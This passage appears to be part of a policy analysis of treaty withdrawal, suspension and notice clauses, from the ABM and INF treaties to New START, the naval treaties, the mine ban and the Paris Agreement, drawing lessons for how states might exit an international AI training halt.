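Article XV of the ABM Treaty contained the extraordinary-events clause and required six months' notice. On December 13, 2001, the United States sent its notice, reproduced in the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Withdrawal From the ABM Treaty*, to Russia, Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine. The United States wrote that since 1972 a number of states and non-state groups had acquired weapons of mass destruction or were trying to. It added that some had recently shown they were prepared to use such weapons against Americans, and that a number of states were developing long-range missiles that could carry them. The United States had therefore concluded that it must develop, test and deploy missile defenses for its territory, its forces abroad and its allies.

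These reasons fit the clause only loosely. The spread of ballistic missiles was related to the treaty's subject, and a North Korean missile aimed at an American city would threaten supreme interests. But missile technology had been spreading for three decades, so it is hard to call this an extraordinary event, and the United States named no hostile country, launch or date in its note. The closest to a sudden event was North Korea's launch of a long-range rocket over Japan in August 1998, more than three years before the note. The attacks of September 11, 2001, were extraordinary, and Bush relied on them when he announced the withdrawal, but the attackers used airliners, which no missile defense would have stopped.

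The timing also counts against the official account. Congress had made it national policy in 1999 to deploy a missile defense as soon as the technology allowed, and Bush had publicly called for moving beyond the treaty on May 1, 2001, four months before the attacks. He came closer to the real reason in December, when he said that the treaty hindered the government from developing defenses. The treaty's drafters had intended it to do so. A state that lost a vote on lifting an AI halt would be in much the same position, since its real complaint would be that the halt stopped it from training models.

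The American Society of International Law's *Proposed Missile Defenses and the ABM Treaty* points out that nobody had the authority to rule on any of this, because the clause was self-judging. The treaty's joint commission could discuss a dispute but not settle it, and neither country accepted the general jurisdiction of the International Court of Justice.

A self-judging clause has one legal limit, which is that a state using it must act in good faith. The International Court of Justice held this in a 2008 case between Djibouti and France about judicial assistance. A government that invented its reasons would breach this requirement. The United States probably met it in 2001, because American officials plainly believed that missiles from hostile states were a growing danger. An outvoted government under an AI halt would also find it easy to believe sincerely that a rival was cheating or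 catching up.

In *Russian President Vladimir Putin's response to the U.S. decision to withdraw* (2001), Putin did not contest the American right to leave the ABM Treaty, accepting that it allowed each party to withdraw in extraordinary circumstances. He called the decision a mistake but said it did not threaten Russia's security because Russian missiles could penetrate any defense. The withdrawal took effect on June 13, 2002.

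### Russia's answer, at the time and later

Russia had already prepared a legal response. START II, which the two presidents signed in 1993, would have banned land-based missiles with more than one warhead. When the Russian parliament approved it in April 2000, it listed an American exit from the ABM Treaty among the extraordinary events that would entitle Russia to withdraw from START II (Russian Life, *U.S. Withdrawal from the ABM Treaty*, 2000). On June 14, 2002, one day after the American exit, Russia declared that START II no longer bound it. START II had never entered into force, so the declaration had little immediate effect, but it left Russia free to keep building multiple-warhead missiles.

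An AI halt treaty could itself list the only events that justify leaving, such as a finding by inspectors that another party had exceeded the training cap. A departing state would then have less discretion. The Russian list did not limit Russia's discretion, because Russia wrote it alone and used it to secure a reason for leaving.

Meanwhile, on May 24, 2002, the two governments signed the Moscow Treaty, which limited each side to between 1,700 and 2,200 deployed strategic warheads by the end of 2012. Bush had already promised to go down to that range in his speech announcing the ABM withdrawal, so Russia gained a signed commitment but no deeper cuts. The exit terms were looser than before, since Article IV, as printed in Outlook India, let either side leave on three months' notice without giving a reason.

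Supporters of the withdrawal point out that the arms race its critics predicted did not follow. The START I treaty of 1991 had allowed each country 6,000 warheads. Russia declared 1,549 as of September 2022, according to *The United States Accuses Russia of Not Complying with New START Treaty* (2023). The American missile defense also stayed small, with 44 long-range interceptors by the end of 2017. That was fewer than half the number the ABM Treaty had allowed at a single site, although the treaty forbade using them to defend the whole country.

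Critics answer that the arms race did come, but later. In March 2018 Putin presented a set of new weapons designed to get past missile defenses, including a maneuvering hypersonic glider, a nuclear-powered cruise missile and a nuclear-powered torpedo. He described them as Russia's response to the American withdrawal from the ABM Treaty. Soviet engineers had begun work on the glider in the 1980s, so Russia may have wanted such weapons anyway. But the choice of weapons is hard to explain without American missile defenses, because Russia already had cheaper ways to destroy American cities.

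The evidence fits both accounts if the number of weapons is considered separately from their type. Warhead numbers fell for two decades, while Russian designers worked on ways around a US missile defense that they feared might one day be much larger. That fear looks better founded now than it did in 2001, because in January 2025 President Donald Trump ordered a nationwide missile defense with interceptors in space, which the ABM Treaty would have forbidden. The slowness of Russia's response is the part of this case that applies least well to AI. Russia took more than fifteen years to show its answer to the ABM withdrawal, whereas a frontier state could answer a rival's exit from an AI halt by restarting its own training runs within weeks.

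### Who can take a country out of a treaty

Other governments normally treat a withdrawal notice from a president or foreign minister as the act of the state. Domestic law determines whether that person had the authority to send it, and in the United States the law on this has never been clear. The Constitution requires two-thirds of the senators present to approve a treaty but does not mention ending one.

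The Supreme Court avoided the question in *Goldwater v. Carter* (1979). President Jimmy Carter had given a year's notice to end the American defense treaty with Taiwan, as the treaty allowed. Senator Barry Goldwater and other members of Congress sued because Carter had not asked for their approval. A trial judge held that Carter needed the approval of either two-thirds of the Senate or a majority of both houses, and an appeals court reversed that ruling. The Supreme Court, without hearing argument, then ordered the lower court to dismiss the case. Four justices thought the dispute was a political question, meaning one for the elected branches to settle. Justice Lewis Powell thought it was too early to rule because Congress as a whole had not confronted the president. Only Justice William Brennan would have upheld Carter's action, and he relied on the president's power to recognize foreign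 governments, which has no bearing on most treaties.

A legal challenge to the ABM withdrawal also failed. Bush did not ask Congress for approval, and 32 members of the House sued two days before the exit took effect. In *Kucinich v. Bush* (2002), Judge John Bates dismissed the case, holding that individual members could not sue over an injury to Congress as an institution and that the dispute was also a political question. Since then, presidents have had little reason to fear a lawsuit over a withdrawal.

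In December 2019 Congress tried to restrict withdrawal from the Open Skies Treaty by statute. The 1992 treaty let its 34 members fly unarmed observation aircraft over one another's territory. The statute required the administration to notify Congress at least 120 days before giving notice of withdrawal. The Trump administration gave notice in May 2020 without waiting the 120 days, and the Justice Department later argued that the requirement unconstitutionally restricted the president's control over treaties. No court ruled on the statute. The United States left the treaty in November 2020, and Russia left in December 2021.

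In December 2023 Congress passed a stronger law that covers only NATO. It bars the president from leaving the alliance without the approval of two-thirds of the senators present or an act of Congress. Congress could pass a similar law for an AI halt, and a president who ignored it would be in a weaker legal position than Carter or Bush, who acted where Congress had been silent. But nobody has tested the NATO law in court, and Congress would need to find a plaintiff with standing before the notice period ran out.

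China's rule looks stricter than that of the United States, where presidents have left treaties without a legislative decision. China's constitution gives the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress, the legislature's permanent body, the power to decide on both the ratification and the abrogation of treaties and important agreements. A 1990 law adds that withdrawal follows the same procedure as joining. In practice, the Communist Party's leadership controls the Standing Committee, so the committee's vote would be a formality once the leadership had decided. The vote might be as quick as in Russia, where both chambers of parliament approved the suspension of New START in a single day.

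### The INF Treaty: breach, suspension and notice

The INF Treaty of 1987 banned all American and Soviet land-based missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometers, whether nuclear or conventional, as the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Withdrawal from the INF Treaty* (2019) explains. From 2014 on, the United States accused Russia of violating the ban, and later identified the weapon as the 9M729 cruise missile. Russia denied that the missile broke the treaty, according to the South China Morning Post's *Trump formally suspends US role in missile treaty with Russia*. In January 2019 Russian officers displayed one and said its range was 480 kilometers.

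A White House fact sheet listed nearly six years of diplomacy and more than 30 meetings about the Russian missile. On February 2, 2019, the United States suspended its obligations under the INF Treaty with immediate effect and gave six months' notice of withdrawal. Trump said in a White House statement that the withdrawal would go ahead unless Russia destroyed every violating missile and launcher. Russia suspended its own participation in response and did not destroy the missiles.

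The United States gave different legal grounds for withdrawing from the INF Treaty and for suspending it. For the withdrawal, it cited the treaty's extraordinary-events clause and named Russia's violation as the event. For the suspension, it relied on the rule about material breach. Under Article 60 of the Vienna Convention, a breach is material if a party repudiates the treaty without legal grounds or violates a provision "essential to the accomplishment of the object or purpose of the treaty". Flight-testing a missile that the treaty exists to ban would easily qualify, if it happened. The other party to a bilateral treaty may respond to a material breach by ending the treaty or suspending all or part of it. The United States has never ratified the Vienna Convention, but it treats this rule as customary law, which binds states whether or not they have joined a treaty containing it.

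Because of the suspension, the notice period barely constrained the United States. In March 2019, while the INF Treaty was still formally in force, the Pentagon said it would start making components for ground-launched missiles, which the treaty would have prohibited before the suspension on February 2. The withdrawal took effect on August 2. Leone reports in *U.S., Russia Withdraw From INF Treaty* that Secretary of State Mike Pompeo called Russia "solely responsible" for the treaty's end. Sixteen days after the withdrawal, the United States tested a ground-launched cruise missile that flew more than 500 kilometers.

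If a government can accuse a rival of cheating and stop complying the same day, a six-month notice period in an AI halt will bind only governments that have no accusation to make. Article 60 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties is stricter for treaties with many members, but it lets any member suspend the treaty for itself if another's material breach "radically changes the position of every party". The drafters had disarmament treaties in mind, because a country that disarms while its neighbor rearms may be in danger. A frontier state that believed a rival was secretly training a more capable model would make the same argument, and it would not need a vote to suspend the halt for itself.

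Article 65 of the Vienna Convention slows this down a little. A state must notify the others of its claim and wait at least three months for objections before acting, except in cases of special urgency. A government worried about an AI breakthrough would certainly call its case urgent. If another party objects, the parties must seek a peaceful settlement, but they have no duty to accept a judge's decision on whether a breach occurred.

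### New START: suspension without a clause

New START entered into force in February 2011. It limited each country to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads, 700 deployed long-range missiles and heavy bombers, and 800 deployed and non-deployed launchers and bombers (Johnson, 2025, *Sealing Pandora's Box*). Its system of checks was unusually thorough. Each side could make 18 on-site inspections a year, and by February 2023 the two had made 328 inspections and exchanged more than 25,000 notifications. A party could withdraw by citing extraordinary events and giving three months' notice, but the treaty had no provision for suspension.

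Verification under New START broke down before Russia suspended its participation in the treaty. The two governments paused inspections in March 2020 because of COVID-19. When the United States asked to resume them in August 2022, six months after Russia invaded Ukraine, Russia declared all its facilities temporarily exempt from inspection. It argued that American travel restrictions kept its inspectors out. That November it postponed a meeting of the treaty's joint commission and then refused to reschedule it. In January 2023 the State Department reported that Russia was not complying. On February 21, Putin announced the suspension and stressed that Russia was not withdrawing.

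Russia gave two legal grounds for suspending New START. It accused the United States of material breach, and it claimed that Washington's pursuit of Russia's "strategic defeat" in Ukraine was a fundamental change of circumstances under Article 62 of the Vienna Convention. Parsie (2024), in *Has New START Reached a Dead End?*, summarizes the reply of Rose Gottemoeller and Marshall Brown, two of the treaty's American negotiators. They argued that aid to Ukraine did not remove the basis of the treaty or change Russia's obligation to count and limit the same missiles. Their argument seems legally correct. The State Department called the suspension legally invalid and insisted that Russia remained bound by the treaty.

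Even if Russia lost the legal argument, it suffered no practical harm. Chatham House's *Nuclear stability for all put at risk by Putin's speech* (2023) notes that Russia had suspended the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe in the same way in 2007. The United States refused to recognize that suspension, but this did not change what Russia did. Russia formally remained a party to the treaty for another sixteen years.

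Suspension had several advantages over withdrawal. Russia did not have to give three months' notice and could choose which duties to drop. It ended inspections and data exchanges, but promised to respect the numerical limits and to keep giving notice of missile launches. Under Article 72 of the Vienna Convention, parties to a suspended treaty must avoid acts that would obstruct its resumption. IDSA's *Implications of the New START Suspension*, from an Indian defense research institute, suggests that this rule may have guided Russia's approach. Suspension also gave Russia something to bargain with, because it could offer to resume the treaty immediately, while a state that has withdrawn has to negotiate its way back in. Russia's foreign ministry said that the decision could be reversed if the United States made an honest effort at de-escalation, which Parsie interprets as an attempt to change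 American policy on Ukraine.

The United States responded with countermeasures. These are acts that would normally breach a treaty, but international law permits them to push the other side back into compliance if they are proportionate and reversible. The United States withheld its own data in March 2023, voluntarily released a summary in May and stopped routine notifications in June. It did not withdraw, although it could have cited the loss of inspections as an extraordinary event. Gottemoeller and Brown did not think the suspension jeopardized American supreme interests. The National Institute for Public Policy (2023) called that view curious because the Obama administration had hurried the treaty through the Senate by arguing that losing inspections was dangerous.

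Russia's promise to keep the limits had some value because American satellites could still count silos, submarines and bombers, though they were much less useful for counting the warheads inside a missile. The State Department nevertheless judged that Russia had probably stayed within the warhead limit in 2023. Under an AI halt, a government could similarly shut inspectors out of its data centers while promising to respect the cap on training. This would be worse for the other parties, because satellites can show that a data center exists and roughly how much power it uses, but not whether its chips are training a forbidden model or serving customers.

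### After New START expired

New START expired on February 5, 2026. The parties had already used the one extension it allowed, in 2021, so neither had to give notice or hold a vote for it to end. According to the Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026), Putin had offered to keep observing the central limits while the two sides negotiated a new framework, and Trump turned the offer down. Two days after the treaty expired, Lewis and Stein's *(Just Like) New START is Over* (2026) discussed reports of a handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months while the governments talked.

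Those six months produced no treaty. In July, Woolf wrote in *Nuclear Norms in an Era of Renewed Nuclear Competition* (2026) that neither country was under any legally binding restriction on its nuclear forces and that no negotiations were under way. In September the Kremlin's spokesman, Dmitry Peskov, said that talks should have begun "yesterday" (DeCamp, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started 'Yesterday'*, 2026). The United States wanted China to take part. Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on November 19 and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks, but the Arms Control Association reported that no negotiations with either Russia or China were under way as of December.

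An AI halt with a fixed term could end the same way. Supporters of a halt may like an expiry date because it makes joining easier, but it reverses the burden of the lifting rule. When the term ends, governments that want to continue the halt must win everyone's consent, and any frontier state can end its part by declining to sign an extension, without giving notice or naming an extraordinary event.

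### What the clause restrains when a great power leaves

The ABM Treaty's self-judging withdrawal clause did little to stop the United States from leaving, but it did affect the date. In October 2001, Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld postponed several missile-defense tests because they might have violated the treaty. Although it could have ignored a treaty it was about to leave, the United States did not begin building interceptor silos at Fort Greely, Alaska, until June 15, 2002, two days after the withdrawal took effect.

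The United States lost little by waiting out the six-month notice period before leaving the ABM Treaty. Its interceptors weren't ready, no rival was racing to build the same system, and Russia had already said that it felt safe. In 2019, the United States accused Russia of violating the INF Treaty and suspended its own obligations as soon as it gave notice. A government that thought six months might decide who first built a decisive AI system would have a much stronger motive to find grounds for such an accusation.

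The duty to give reasons restrains a great power even less, and may make withdrawal easier. When the United States announced its withdrawal from the ABM Treaty in 2001, it cited threats from terrorists and rogue states, which allowed Putin to tell Russians that the new defenses were not aimed at them. By the time it gave notice under the INF Treaty in 2019, years of complaints about Russia's 9M729 missile had won the support of its NATO allies. In both cases the public explanation made the exit easier for other governments to accept. The duty would have mattered more if someone had been able to reject the explanation and penalize the withdrawing state. The Security Council eventually imposed binding sanctions on North Korea, but the United States, Russia and China can each veto such a resolution against themselves.

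Drafters can at least prevent a party from lawfully skipping the notice period just by alleging a breach. Article 60 yields to a treaty's own provisions on breach, so an AI halt treaty could require every party to keep performing until inspectors had examined the alleged violation and reported within, say, thirty days. A great power could still defy that rule and start training at once, but it would be in open breach, and the others could respond without first arguing about whether its suspension was lawful.

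## When one departure brings others: the Washington Naval Treaty and the mine ban

The American withdrawal ended the ABM Treaty because that treaty had only two sides. An AI halt would probably have more members, and after one left, the others would have to decide whether to keep restraining themselves. Japan's notice of withdrawal in 1934 ended the Washington Naval Treaty for all five parties, whereas the 1997 convention banning anti-personnel mines lost five members in under two months but still has about 160.

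### One notice that ended the treaty for all

The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 stopped a race in battleship building among the United States, the British Empire, Japan, France and Italy. It is one of the closest historical parallels to an AI halt among great powers, because the parties abandoned building programs already under way. The treaty let them build new capital ships (battleships and battlecruisers) only to replace old ones (Foreign Relations of the United States, *Conference on the Limitation of Armament*, 1922). It capped total replacement tonnage at 525,000 tons each for the United States and Britain, 315,000 for Japan, and 175,000 each for France and Italy, and it limited each ship to 35,000 tons. It also barred new fortifications and naval bases on many Pacific islands, which made it harder for the American fleet to operate near Japan.

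Under Article XXIII, the treaty would run until December 31, 1936, and then continue until a party ended it. Any one government could end it for all five by giving two years' notice, and all five had to meet in conference within a year of that notice. The same article was therefore both the treaty's lifting rule and its withdrawal clause.

Japan gave notice on December 29, 1934, two days before the last date on which notice could end the treaty in 1936. The formal notice, reprinted in *Chronik der Staatsverträge* (1935), was one sentence long and gave no reasons, since Article XXIII required none. Saito gave the reasons separately in *The Japanese Ambassador (Saito) to the Secretary of State*. Japan would no longer accept a ratio that fixed its fleet at three-fifths of the American or British one. It had asked the other powers to give notice jointly, and none agreed. Saito added that Japan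 had no intention of building up its navy.

*Statement of the Secretary of State, Mr. Cordell Hull* (1934) acknowledged Japan's right to end the treaty and pointed out that its limits still had two years to run, which left time to negotiate. Two years was four times the notice the United States gave under the ABM Treaty. The powers negotiated at a conference that opened in London in December 1935, but the extra months didn't bring them closer on the ratio.

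Japan proposed a "common upper limit", a single ceiling for every navy. The American delegation replied that equal fleets would not make the countries equally secure, as reported in the cable *The Chairman of the American Delegation (Davis) to the Secretary of State*. A country with long sea routes and distant possessions needs more ships to be as safe as one that can keep its fleet close to home. The geographic point was right, but the argument also suited the two powers at the top of the ratio. Japan left the conference on January 15, 1936. An AI halt could lead to the same dispute, because a cap on training would freeze the current ranking of AI developers, and a government in second or third place might refuse to renew it on those terms.

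The treaty restricted building battleships but not preparing to build them. In the month Japan walked out, Britain approved a schedule for ten new battleships, according to the historian Matthew Wright's account for Navy General Board. Workers laid the keels of the first two, *King George V* and *Prince of Wales*, on January 1, 1937, the day after the treaty lapsed (Evening Post, *TWO NEW BATTLESHIPS*, 1937). Japanese naval architects had meanwhile been designing the *Yamato*, which would displace well over 60,000 tons. The Kure arsenal laid her keel on November 4, 1937 (WW2DB, *4 Nov 1937*).

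An AI halt could have the same gap. If it banned large training runs but let a departing state buy chips, build data centers and test its methods on small models during the notice period, that state could start a large run on the day its exit took effect.

Ending the treaty for everyone helped the other powers in one way, because Japan gained no head start over rivals still bound by the limits, whereas a state leaving an AI halt would gain one if the others stayed in. Japan also lost the ban on new American bases in the Pacific. A government that wants to be the only one free to build has less reason to give notice if doing so ends the treaty for everyone. Japan gave notice anyway because it objected to the ratio itself and expected to do better without one.

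### The escalator clause as a substitute for leaving

After Japan left the London conference, the United States, Britain and France signed a weaker treaty on March 25, 1936. Davis (1936), in *Statement by the Honorable Norman H. Davis*, told senators that only Britain and the United States would accept continued limits on total tonnage. The new treaty instead limited the size and guns of each ship, and required governments to tell one another about a ship at least four months before laying its keel. Davis thought Japan had ended the old treaty because it was too rigid, and hoped a looser one would last longer.

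The *Treaty for the Limitation of Naval Armament*, reproduced by NavWeaps, had a fixed term, to the end of 1942, and no withdrawal clause. It offered several narrower ways out, the most important being Article 25, the escalator clause. If a country outside the treaty authorized, built or acquired a ship above the limits, any party could also exceed them as far as it considered necessary for its security. That party had to tell the others how far it meant to go and why. All the parties then had three months to agree on keeping the departures as small as possible. After that, every party was free to exceed the limits, subject to whatever they had agreed.

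A separate provision, which Wright also calls an escalator clause, covered guns. The limit was 14 inches, but it would rise to 16 if any of the five Washington powers had not accepted it by April 1, 1937. By early that year Japan was the main holdout. *The Secretary of State to the Ambassador in Japan (Grew)*, a US State Department document, lists Italy, Germany and the Soviet Union among the governments that had agreed to 14 inches. Japan refused, and the limit rose. Britain, which had pressed for the lower limit, could not use the larger guns on its next ships because it had needed to order their guns by late 1936. The United States was on a different schedule and switched its new battleships to 16-inch guns. When a limit depends on what an outsider does, it will favor the member that can change its plans fastest.

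Article 25 was first used in 1938, after reports reached London that Japan was building 43,000-ton battleships. Foreign Secretary Anthony Eden told Parliament that on February 5, Britain, France and the United States had asked Japan for explicit assurances that the reports were false, and had said they would otherwise resume their freedom of action (Hansard, 1938). Japan declined to disclose its plans. According to Papers Past's *NAVY STRENGTH*, it argued that a country with a weaker navy depends on secrecy.

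The three governments still had no proof. An American diplomat's cable, *The Chargé in the United Kingdom (Johnson) to the Secretary of State*, describes a meeting in March at which the French representative said that France could not establish with certainty that Japan was building such ships. He asked his allies to consider how the first departure from the treaty would affect France, because its neighbor Germany had accepted the same limits and would presumably want to be released from them too. British officials had already given the Japanese ambassador a list of assurances that might make escalation unnecessary, but they were not hopeful, and the effort failed.

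Britain and the United States invoked the clause at the end of March. On June 30, they and France signed a protocol raising the limit to 45,000 tons. Alfred Duff Cooper, who headed the Admiralty, told Parliament that this was more than Britain had wanted and the lowest figure the three could agree on (Hansard). Britain said it would stay at 40,000 tons for the time being and hoped the other European navies would too. Wright explains that British dockyards could not take a much bigger ship, while the US Navy had been sketching ships of 49,000 tons. Germany signed a similar protocol the same day, and Italy acceded in December (UK Parliament, *Protocol modifying the Treaty of the 25th March, 1936*, 1938).

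As its drafters intended, the escalator clause kept one outsider's ships from destroying the treaty. But the new limit reflected the wishes of the member that wanted the biggest ships. The Allies had also badly underestimated the *Yamato*. Wright adds that of the countries designing or building new battleships in the mid-1930s, only Britain, France and the United States felt obliged to meet the limits. War made the remaining limits irrelevant before the treaty expired.

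An AI halt could use this mechanism, for instance by letting members raise the training cap after three months' consultation if a non-member exceeded it. That would give a nervous government an alternative to leaving. But the non-member might finish its training run within those three months, and a false report of such a run could raise the cap for everybody.

### Five exits from the mine ban

The Ottawa Convention of 1997 bans the use, production, stockpiling and transfer of anti-personnel mines. Its Article 20, in the text published by UNMAS (the UN Mine Action Service), gives each party the right to withdraw "in exercising its national sovereignty". The departing state must notify all the other parties, the UN Secretary-General as depositary, and the Security Council, and must fully explain its reasons. Unlike an extraordinary-events clause, Article 20 doesn't restrict what those reasons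 may be. Withdrawal takes effect six months after the Secretary-General receives the notice or, if the state is engaged in an armed conflict on that date, when the conflict ends.

In March 2025 the defense ministers of Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland jointly called on their countries to leave the Ottawa Convention, and Finland later joined them (Ukrinform's *Lithuania officially withdraws from Ottawa Convention banning anti-personnel mines*). The three Baltic states gave notice on June 27, 2025, and left on December 27. Finland gave notice on July 10 and left on January 10, 2026. Poland left on February 20. *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty* (Abramson, 2026) calls this the largest number of departures from any humanitarian disarmament treaty.

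All five governments cited Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. Finland gave defense and the worsening security environment as its reasons, according to Ukrinform's *Finland officially withdraws from Ottawa landmine treaty*. These reasons are easier to believe than the American ones of 2001. All five countries border Russia, which never joined the convention and has used mines heavily in Ukraine, and mines are a cheap way to slow an invading army. But Russia was already outside the convention when each of the five joined, so the change was in their estimate of the danger.

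The five states also seem to have respected the notice period. Lithuania's defense ministry planned to open formal talks on buying or producing mines only after the exit took effect, according to The Baltic Times' *Lithuania formally withdraws from Ottawa Convention* (2025). Waiting six months did them little harm, because none of them was at war.

The governments seem to have coordinated their departures more than they followed one another's example. They faced the same threat and planned together, and each might well have left even if the others had not, though leaving together probably reduced the diplomatic damage. Lithuania had already shown that it would act alone when it left the convention on cluster munitions in March 2025. Norway, which also borders Russia, has stayed in the mine ban, and no wave of exits has followed outside the region.

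The convention is nevertheless in trouble. Mines and explosive remnants of war killed or injured at least 6,929 people in 2025, the most since 2020, and Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2026) attributes this partly to new use, production and acquisition of mines. The five exits can't explain the figure, since the earliest took effect four days before the year ended, and any effect they have will show up in later years.

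### Leaving during a war

Ukraine had the strongest military reason of any party to leave the mine ban convention, but under Article 20 its withdrawal could not take effect until the war was over. President Volodymyr Zelensky approved a decree on withdrawal in June 2025, and Ukraine then announced that it was suspending the convention for the duration of the war. Canada, the UN and legal experts replied that the convention does not allow suspension (Global Rift's *The Ottawa Treaty at 29* (2026)).

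The objectors have the better legal argument. The parties promised never to use anti-personnel mines "under any circumstances", and the rule on armed conflict would be pointless if a state at war could suspend the convention instead. But the objections have not changed Ukraine's position, just as American objections did not make Russia resume its duties under New START.

The rule's drafters wanted the ban to hold when states would be most tempted to use mines. The naval treaties took the opposite approach. Under Article XXII of the Washington treaty, a party at war could suspend most of its obligations until the fighting ended if it judged that the war affected its naval defense. The other parties would then consult, and if they failed to agree, each of them could do the same. The naval powers assumed, probably correctly, that no government would honor a limit on warships during a war.

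The 2017 Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons is harder to leave than the mine ban. Its Article 17 uses the extraordinary-events formula and requires twelve months' notice rather than six. A state that is party to an armed conflict when the twelve months end remains bound until it is no longer party to one. As written, this is among the most demanding withdrawal clauses in arms control, but it has never restrained a nuclear power because none has joined the treaty.

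Both treaties leave open who decides whether a state is in an armed conflict, and neither requires the conflict to be related to the weapon. Read literally, the rule could prevent a great power from leaving for years. If the United States had given notice under such a clause and the notice period had ended in March 2026, its withdrawal would not have taken effect while it was fighting Iran. A government in that position would be tempted to deny that its operations amounted to an armed conflict.

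The rule also gives any government that expects a war a reason to announce its withdrawal well before the fighting starts. Estonia could leave because it was at peace, while Ukraine, already under attack, could not. An AI halt that blocked exits during a war or an international crisis would create the same incentive. Each sign of trouble could lead some governments to give notice as a precaution, which other governments would see as a further sign of trouble.

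### Whether exits spread and whether they kill

Larger datasets make it possible to test whether departures usually end an institution. *When do member state withdrawals lead to the death of international organizations?* (von Borzyskowski and Vabulas, 2024) followed 532 organizations from 1909 to 2014. An organization counted as dead if it fell below three members, held no plenary meeting for ten years or dissolved its secretariat, unless it merged or had a successor. By this definition, 136 died.

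On average, a withdrawal did not detectably raise the risk that the organization would die in the following year, and neither did a larger number of withdrawals in the same year. Only about 13% of withdrawals were from organizations that later died, and only 7% of the organizations that died had lost a member first. The departing state eventually rejoined in 40% of cases.

The result for group departures is the less certain of the two. An earlier draft, von Borzyskowski and Vabulas's *When is Withdrawal from International Organizations Deadly?*, reported that an organization's risk of death rose as a larger share of its members left. The published estimates point the same way but are too imprecise to distinguish from no effect. Mass departures are rare, and some are harmless, as when four Central European states left a regional trade agreement in 2004 because they were joining the European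 Union.

In earlier work, the same two political scientists found that contagion, where one exit leads to another, is among the main drivers of withdrawal, along with a growing gap between a state's preferences and those of the other members. The two are hard to separate because states that drift away from an organization often share a reason for doing so, as the five did with the mine ban. Exits can also discourage imitation. Support for European integration rose in other member states after Britain's difficult departure from the European Union.

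Which state leaves an organization matters more than how many leave. Going by the published coefficient, the departure of a founding member raised the organization's risk of death about fivefold in the following year. The departure of an economically powerful member was associated with survival, where "economically powerful" means in the top fifth of states by GDP or among the organization's three largest economies. None of the twelve organizations that the United States left between 1919 and 2011 died, and it later rejoined six of them.

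This is thin evidence that an AI halt could survive the loss of a leading state. The estimate implies a risk of practically zero, probably only because no organization in the data happened to die in the year after a powerful member left. Over longer periods, five of the 51 organizations that lost such a member did die. The two findings also conflict when applied to a halt, because the United States and China would be its most powerful members and almost certainly among its founders.

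Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas also caution that a founder's exit may be a symptom of decline. When the Warsaw Pact's founders left, the end of the Cold War had already removed its purpose. Survival is also a weak test, because an organization that keeps its secretariat and meets every ten years counts as surviving even if it no longer restrains anyone.

### When the rest of the treaty stands

By default, under Article 55 of the Vienna Convention, a multilateral treaty does not end merely because withdrawals have left it with fewer parties than it needed to enter into force. Negotiators who want one withdrawal to end the treaty for everyone have to write that into the text, as they did in the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922.

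Whether the remaining members keep complying depends mostly on how much their restraint is worth without the state that left. Since 1986 the International Whaling Commission has had a moratorium on commercial whaling, which a three-quarters majority can lift. Japan lobbied for years to end it, lost a vote in September 2018, and left the commission in June 2019. It resumed commercial whaling the next day, but only in its own waters, and gave up its hunt in the Antarctic. This is the closest real example of a state leaving after it lost a vote on lifting a halt. The moratorium still applies to the remaining members, and it survived because Japanese whaling posed no threat to countries that had stopped.

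Organizations that tried to control the price of a commodity fared worse when a member left. In 1991, Australia gave notice that it was leaving the International Bauxite Association, a group of countries that mined the ore used to make aluminum. Australia produced about 30% of the world's supply, so the remaining members could no longer affect the price by restraining their own output. The association collapsed within a few years.

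An AI halt resembles the bauxite case more than the whaling one. If a country without large data centers left, the halt would lose very little. If the United States or China left and began training, the other would probably leave too, or claim a right to suspend its obligations, rather than hold back while its main rival pulled ahead. The smaller members might keep the treaty formally in force, with a secretariat and annual meetings, even though the only two countries it was meant to stop were both training.

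## Clauses that make leaving slow or costly: Paris, the WHO, the Energy Charter and the EU

If one frontier state's withdrawal could defeat the purpose of an AI halt, the treaty's drafters have good reason to make leaving slow or expensive. Arms control offers few models, because most of its withdrawal clauses require only reasons and a few months' notice. Agreements in other fields are more restrictive. The Paris Agreement on climate change makes a departing state wait for years. The United States joined the World Health Organization (WHO) on the condition that it would settle its dues before leaving. The Energy Charter Treaty protects foreign investors for twenty years after a country's exit, and the European Union negotiates terms with any member that leaves. At least one government has tested each of these arrangements since 2014.

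### Paris: four years in the first case, one in the second

In the Paris Agreement of 2015, nearly every country promised to set itself a target for greenhouse gas emissions and to report on its progress. Article 28 combines a lock-in period with a notice period (United Nations, *Paris Agreement*, 2025). A party must wait three years after the agreement enters into force for it before giving notice, and the withdrawal takes effect a year after the depositary receives the notice. *Never Let Me Go* (Huikuri and Shim, 2024) measures the strictness of an investment treaty by how long it would bind a state that tried to leave the day after ratifying it. By that measure, the Paris Agreement bound its first members for four years.

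Those four years happened to cover almost all of Donald Trump's first term. The agreement entered into force on November 4, 2016, four days before he won the presidency. Trump announced on June 1, 2017, that the United States would leave, but under Article 28 it could not give notice until November 4, 2019. It gave notice that day, and the exit took effect a year later, the day after Trump lost the election to Joe Biden. Biden accepted the agreement again on his first day in office. The United States rejoined on February 19, 2021, according to a timeline by the Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program, after 107 days outside.

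Huikuri and Shim conclude that the clause essentially muted the effect of the American withdrawal. That is truer of American membership than of American policy. The Paris Agreement lets each government choose its own target and does not legally oblige it to meet that target, so Trump was able to abandon the American target on the day he announced the withdrawal. The delay preserved a seat that the next president wanted to use, but it would have preserved very little if Trump had won in 2020.

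An AI halt would have stricter obligations, so a long delay before exit would matter more and be harder to bear. A government that had to forgo training for four years after deciding to leave would be much more tempted to cheat, or to accuse a rival of cheating and suspend the treaty, than one that only had to keep filing emissions reports.

The United States also had a faster way out in 2017. Under Article 28(3) of the Paris Agreement, a state that leaves the parent treaty, the 1992 United Nations Framework Convention on Climate Change, also leaves Paris. The convention has its own three-year lock-in, but that had expired in the 1990s, so Trump could have left both on one year's notice. If negotiators attached an AI halt to a broader AI treaty, they would need to make sure the broader treaty was no easier to leave.

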